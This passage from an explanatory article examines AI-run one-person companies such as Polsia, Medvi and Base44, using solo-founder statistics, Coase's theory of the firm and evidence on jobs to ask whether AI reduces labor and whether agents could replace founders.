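Polsia comes much closer to the strict definition of a one-person company. Its founder, Ben Broca, who also goes by Ben Cera, was an early employee of CloudKitchens, a company started by Uber co-founder Travis Kalanick. Polsia sells an AI "co-founder" that is supposed to build and run a business from a customer's idea. It writes the product's code, answers customers, runs ads, and emails the owner a nightly report on its work and next steps.

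In March 2026, Broca said that Polsia had a revenue run rate of $4.5 million and that he was its only employee (Garfinkle, 2026, *The one-person unicorn*). By May, the run rate was approaching $10 million and he had raised $30 million at a $250 million valuation, according to Chowdhry's *Polsia*. Polsia's own AI ran most of the fundraising, according to the business podcast GTMnow. In *The Closest Thing Yet to Sam Altman's One-Person Unicorn*, Schneider (2026) found no higher valuation for a truly solo company.

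Broca also relies on outside firms. He told Garfinkle he uses a law firm instead of an in-house lawyer and an infrastructure company instead of an engineering team, an arrangement he calls a "virtual team". This is ordinary outsourcing, on a far smaller scale than Medvi's, and some versions of the bet would allow it.

Broca's reasons for working alone are partly promotional. He told Garfinkle that he was at first alone only "for now", but people online were so impressed that it was becoming "almost like an odd performance". Having no employees is good advertising for a company that sells AI to people who don't want employees. But his working alone doesn't show that Polsia would grow more slowly, or be worth less, if he hired ten people.

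Investors paid about 25 times Polsia's run rate, so the valuation also reflects expected growth. At that multiple, Polsia would need a run rate of $40 million to be worth $1 billion, and Medvi would have been worth $10 billion based on its 2025 sales. Whether a one-person company is worth $1 billion therefore depends heavily on what investors expect of the business.

Polsia's revenue may not last. Its customers pay for AI to run their businesses, and in the trials by Bottleneck Labs and Andon Labs, agents that ran businesses by themselves lost money or earned nothing. Customers who have the same experience will presumably cancel. Serving them can also be expensive. Broca lost money on many accounts when he used Anthropic's Claude to handle customers' requests, and he switched to free Chinese models, according to Sina Finance's *AI助力“一人公司”崛起* (2026). That article is an AI-compiled summary,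 so its details may be unreliable.

Base44, which lets people build apps by describing them, is a popular example of how quickly a solo founder can create something valuable. Maor Shlomo started it alone, and about six months later, in June 2025, the website company Wix bought it for $80 million, less than a tenth of $1 billion. According to press reports at the time, Base44 had eight employees when it was sold.

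Midjourney, whose image generator Gallagher used for Medvi's ads, is probably worth more than $1 billion, but it has never been close to a one-person company. Press reports put its 2023 revenue at about $200 million and its staff at about 40. It has taken no outside investment, so, like Medvi, it has no official valuation. At ten times revenue, it would have been worth about $2 billion.

| Company | People on payroll | Revenue | Valuation or sale price |
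|---|---|---|---|
| Medvi | 2 | $401 million in 2025 | None |
| Polsia | 1 | Run rate of nearly $10 million in May 2026 | $250 million |
| Base44 | About 8 | Not known for a full year before the sale | $80 million |
| Midjourney | About 40 | About $200 million in 2023 | None |

Polsia, with one person, is valued at $250 million. That is more than three times what Facebook paid per employee for Instagram, one of the companies that inspired the idea of a one-person unicorn, but well below what it paid per employee for WhatsApp.

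## What would one-person companies mean for jobs?

The United States has 29.8 million one-person businesses, which bring in $1.7 trillion a year, according to Census Bureau figures cited by the business magazine Success. That is an average of about $57,000 each. Large ones are much rarer, but the payments company Stripe found that the number with more than $1 million in annual revenue doubled between 2023 and 2025, and that the number above $10 million nearly tripled, Sina Finance reports. A company with $10 million in revenue, valued at ten times that revenue, would be worth $100 million, a tenth of the value of a unicorn.

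Stripe's count is probably an estimate. *The age of the solopreneur* (Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank, 2026), written by three Stripe economists, says the company cannot tell one-person businesses from employers when they sign up. Sina Finance gives no starting number, so the doubling could involve hundreds of businesses or many thousands.

Longer comparisons are complicated by a change in how the Census Bureau counts one-person businesses. About 4 million solo operators had sales above $100,000 in 2023, twice as many as in the early 2010s, according to DoNews, which published an AI-written summary of a Wall Street Journal report. But until 2022 the bureau assumed that any business above a certain revenue had employees, even if the owner reported none. It then raised the thresholds, and its count of high-earning one-person businesses rose sharply, as Tedeschi and colleagues explain. Some of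 the growth since the early 2010s may therefore come from better counting.

The most quoted figures are about solo founders, who may have employees. They come from Carta, whose software tracks who owns a startup's shares. Walker and Shad (2025) found in *Solo Founders Report 2025* that solo founders started 23.7% of new companies in 2019 and 36.3% in the first half of 2025. Carta's *Founder Ownership Report 2026* (2026) gives about 36% for all of 2025.

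Stripe's figure is much higher. Solo founders started 63% of the corporations formed through its incorporation service in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Solo founding is at an all-time high* (Carey, 2026). The gap probably arises because Stripe counts companies when they incorporate, while Carta counts them later, when some founders have found a partner, an explanation offered in *Solo founders are 63% of new startups in 2026 (Stripe)* (2026).

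Solo founders hire sooner than teams do. Walker and Shad put the median time from incorporation to first employee at 399 days for solo founders and 480 for companies with several founders. Solo founders have more work to hand over, which may explain the difference. Sina Finance reports that Claire Vo ran ChatPRD alone for nine months before she recruited engineers, though other reports still describe her as its only full-time employee.

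Many solo founders earn little. Carey found that the median solo startup's first-six-month revenue fell by 23% in 2025, while revenue at the top tenth rose by 19%. Sina Finance reports that Samir Ahmad left Verizon after almost 20 years and used AI to plan and market a coaching business. The business failed within months, and he took a full-time job at a utility company. The same article mentions rapid growth in one-person companies in China but calls it unconfirmed because it found no official count.

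### Why a small payroll can hide a lot of labor

In *The Nature of the Firm*, the economist Ronald Coase (1937) argued that companies hire people because buying each piece of work from someone else has its own costs. The buyer has to find out what the work should cost and negotiate a contract for each job. An employment contract replaces those agreements with one, in which the worker accepts the employer's directions within certain limits. This is especially useful when the employer doesn't yet know exactly what it will need.

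Organizing work inside a company also has a cost, which tends to rise as the company grows and the person in charge has more to coordinate. In Coase's account, a company expands until doing one more task itself would cost as much as buying it from outside. Two companies can therefore use the same amount of labor to sell the same product and have very different payrolls, because one hires employees for work that the other buys from outside.

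Medvi had $401 million in sales in 2025, or about $200 million per employee. Its older rival Hims & Hers had $2.4 billion in revenue and 2,442 employees, or about $983,000 each, according to The Star. Medvi looks about 200 times as productive, but other companies supply its doctors, pharmacies and call staff.

Counting only about 406 outside workers, if they all worked full-time on Medvi's orders, would bring its revenue per worker down to Hims's level. Medvi's two main suppliers have about 700 employees between them, though nobody has published how many work on Medvi's orders, and the 700 may not include the pharmacies' staff. Hims's figure is rough too, because it also uses a network of online doctors, who may not all be on its payroll.

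Polsia is a better test than Medvi of whether AI reduces the need for labor, because when Medvi sends a prescription to an outside doctor, a person still does the work. Polsia's founder, Ben Broca, uses agents instead of engineers, and Sina Finance reports that he has saved millions of dollars in salaries. Coase measured a firm's size by how much activity its head organizes, so by his definition Polsia is larger than its payroll of one suggests.

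AI could make outsourcing easier or harder. Noahpinion's *Will AI make companies outsource more, or less?*, an essay by the economics writer Noah Smith, cites a study of France in the 2000s in which firms that got broadband spent more on outsourcing and employed a narrower range of occupations. AI could continue that trend by making it cheaper to find and check suppliers. But it also lets fraudsters invent companies and fake reviews, and an agent that was reliable last month may not be after an update. If checking suppliers becomes expensive enough, companies will want to do more work themselves. Smith thinks the result may be a vast number of one-person businesses alongside a few enormous employers.

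### More businesses, fewer jobs or richer founders?

The most hopeful view is that AI lets people start businesses they could not have started before. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Liya Palagashvili's (2026) testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *AI and the American Workforce*. She found that between early 2024 and early 2026, applications to start businesses that showed no sign of planning to hire rose by 26.8% in the sectors most exposed to AI, such as professional services and finance, and fell by 0.4% in construction and wholesale trade. Applications from businesses likely to hire fell by 6.4% in the exposed sectors.

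Palagashvili found a similar pattern among workers. Self-employment without staff rose by 20% in the ten occupations most exposed to AI between 2022–23 and 2025, and barely changed in the ten least exposed. She says none of this proves that AI was the cause. Federal surveys also don't show whether people became self-employed because they saw an opportunity or because they could not find a job. According to Sina Finance, Rembrand Koning, who studies entrepreneurship at Harvard Business School, thinks that some people start companies after a long and unsuccessful job search.

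Koning also asked what would happen to total employment if every company hired fewer people but there were four times as many companies. He and a colleague found that AI-focused startups have about 25% fewer employees than other startups. If all startups shrank by that much, total startup employment would stay the same with a third more startups and triple with four times as many. Making up for the jobs lost to one-person companies would be harder. If companies that would have had ten workers had only one, it would take ten times as many companies to keep employment the same, and all of them would have to find customers.

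A gloomier view is that AI mainly removes jobs. Technology companies had laid off more than 115,000 people in 2026 by late May, nearly as many as the 124,000 in all of 2025, according to the Fortune article *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs apocalypse prophecies* (Rogelberg, 2026). Meta, Amazon and Snap were among the companies that cited AI as a reason. But the total covers layoffs for any reason, and companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. It also leaves out jobs that were never created, as in the case of Broca, who has never hired an engineer.

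Several studies have found little change in overall employment or unemployment that they could connect with generative AI, according to Palagashvili's July 2026 testimony. This is good evidence against mass job loss so far, but it is of little use for judging the effect of one-person companies. Official surveys count a founder as employed even if they work all week and earn almost nothing. Payroll data, by contrast, leave out people who quit a job to work alone.

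Evidence from inside companies also shows little sign of large job losses. Palagashvili cites a survey in which about 95% of firms using AI reported no change in total employment, and an experiment in which startups that used AI gained more customers and revenue but did not need less labor. The most worrying evidence is about people aged 22 to 25, who seem to be having more trouble getting into the occupations most exposed to AI. But hiring in many of those occupations began to fall before ChatGPT was released, so AI may not be the main reason.

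Jobs could also survive while more of the income goes to founders and AI suppliers. Economists would look for this shift in labor's share of income, the part of a country's total income that employees receive as pay and benefits. That share is roughly half in the United States.

One-person companies could lower that share without making any worker poorer. If a designer leaves a $100,000 job and earns $100,000 from her own clients, the money generally moves from employee pay to business income in the national accounts. The share also falls when large companies' profits grow faster than wages, as they might during an AI investment boom. No published estimate appears to separate these effects.

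The evidence that founders are gaining is stronger for individual companies. Medvi kept 16.2% of its sales as profit in 2025, compared with 5.5% at Hims, and had no outside investors to share that with. Four years ago, solo founders in the top tenth of Stripe's sample made about 34 times as much revenue in their first six months as the median solo founder. Carey reports that by 2025 they made 61 times as much.

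Whether AI suppliers take a large share of the money is less clear. Investors expect them to earn a great deal. Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, and OpenAI at $852 billion not long before (Nolan, 2026, *AI is supercharging the timeline from founding to unicorn status*). But Medvi spent more on telehealth platforms and marketing than on software of any kind, and Polsia cut its costs by switching to free Chinese models. A founder who can switch that easily has no reason to give most of the profit to an AI company.

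### What Altman and Amodei now say about jobs

The two chief executives who did most to popularize the one-person unicorn had also warned that AI would eliminate many office jobs. Rogelberg reported that both softened those warnings in May 2026. Altman said he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact and had expected it to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then, though he added that it still might. He changed his mind partly because of an experiment in which he let AI answer his email and Slack messages. He went back to answering them himself because he cared about dealing with people.

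According to Rogelberg, Amodei had warned that AI could wipe out half of white-collar jobs. He now argued that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10%, which will expand to fill their time and make them ten times as productive. But for everyone to keep working the same hours, customers would have to want ten times as much of what workers produce. That may happen with software, which many small businesses still can't afford to have built. It is less likely with payroll processing, since a company needs to run payroll only once each payday.

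His argument is also hard to reconcile with his prediction of a one-person unicorn, where the founder alone does the last 10% of every job. Both predictions could come true if the people these companies don't hire found work elsewhere or started their own companies.

Fortune pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to go public, at estimated valuations of about $1 trillion each. That gave them a reason to sound less alarming, just as selling AI gives them a reason to promote solo founders. But the evidence had also changed. The Yale Budget Lab had found no significant shift in the mix of occupations since ChatGPT's launch, and Altman's admission fits that finding. Anthropic had not dropped its warnings altogether. That same week, its co-founder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing labor on a very large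 scale, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026).

### Could agents replace the founder too?

If agents can replace every employee, they may also be able to replace the founder, and Altman and his friends are now betting on a company with no people. Coase describes the head of a firm as a coordinator who decides what each part should do, and a model that can run a sales team, a support desk and an accounts department already does much of that.

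Under current law, a company still needs an owner, but owning a company is not a job. Shareholders own large companies without working at them, and the founder of a fully automated company could be in the same position, with income from ownership but no role in the business.

Legal responsibility gives people somewhat more to do. Someone has to answer to regulators, sign contracts and face the consequences when an agent sends false invoices. This could be substantial work at a company that sells prescription drugs, because a person who is liable for an agent's mistakes has good reason to check what it does. A simple app might require only a few hours of this work a month.

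Judgment is the strongest reason to expect that companies will still need founders for now. Agents showed little of it in the trials by Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs, and a good founder would have prevented many of their mistakes. Sina Finance reports that Vo thinks people overestimate how much AI helped her and underestimate her own effort, and that she considers her contacts and reputation essential. An agent can't easily copy a reputation, though it could earn one over time. Agents' judgment will probably improve as models do, so founders may not keep this advantage.

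The one-person unicorn may therefore depend on a period in which agents can replace a company's staff but not the person directing them. After that, founders could lose business to their own customers as well as to rivals. Coase noted that buyers can always go back to the open market if the head of a firm fails to organize work more cheaply than the market does. If agents could run a business without supervision, Polsia's customers could instruct Claude or a free Chinese model directly, and they would pay Polsia only for something they couldn't get that way.
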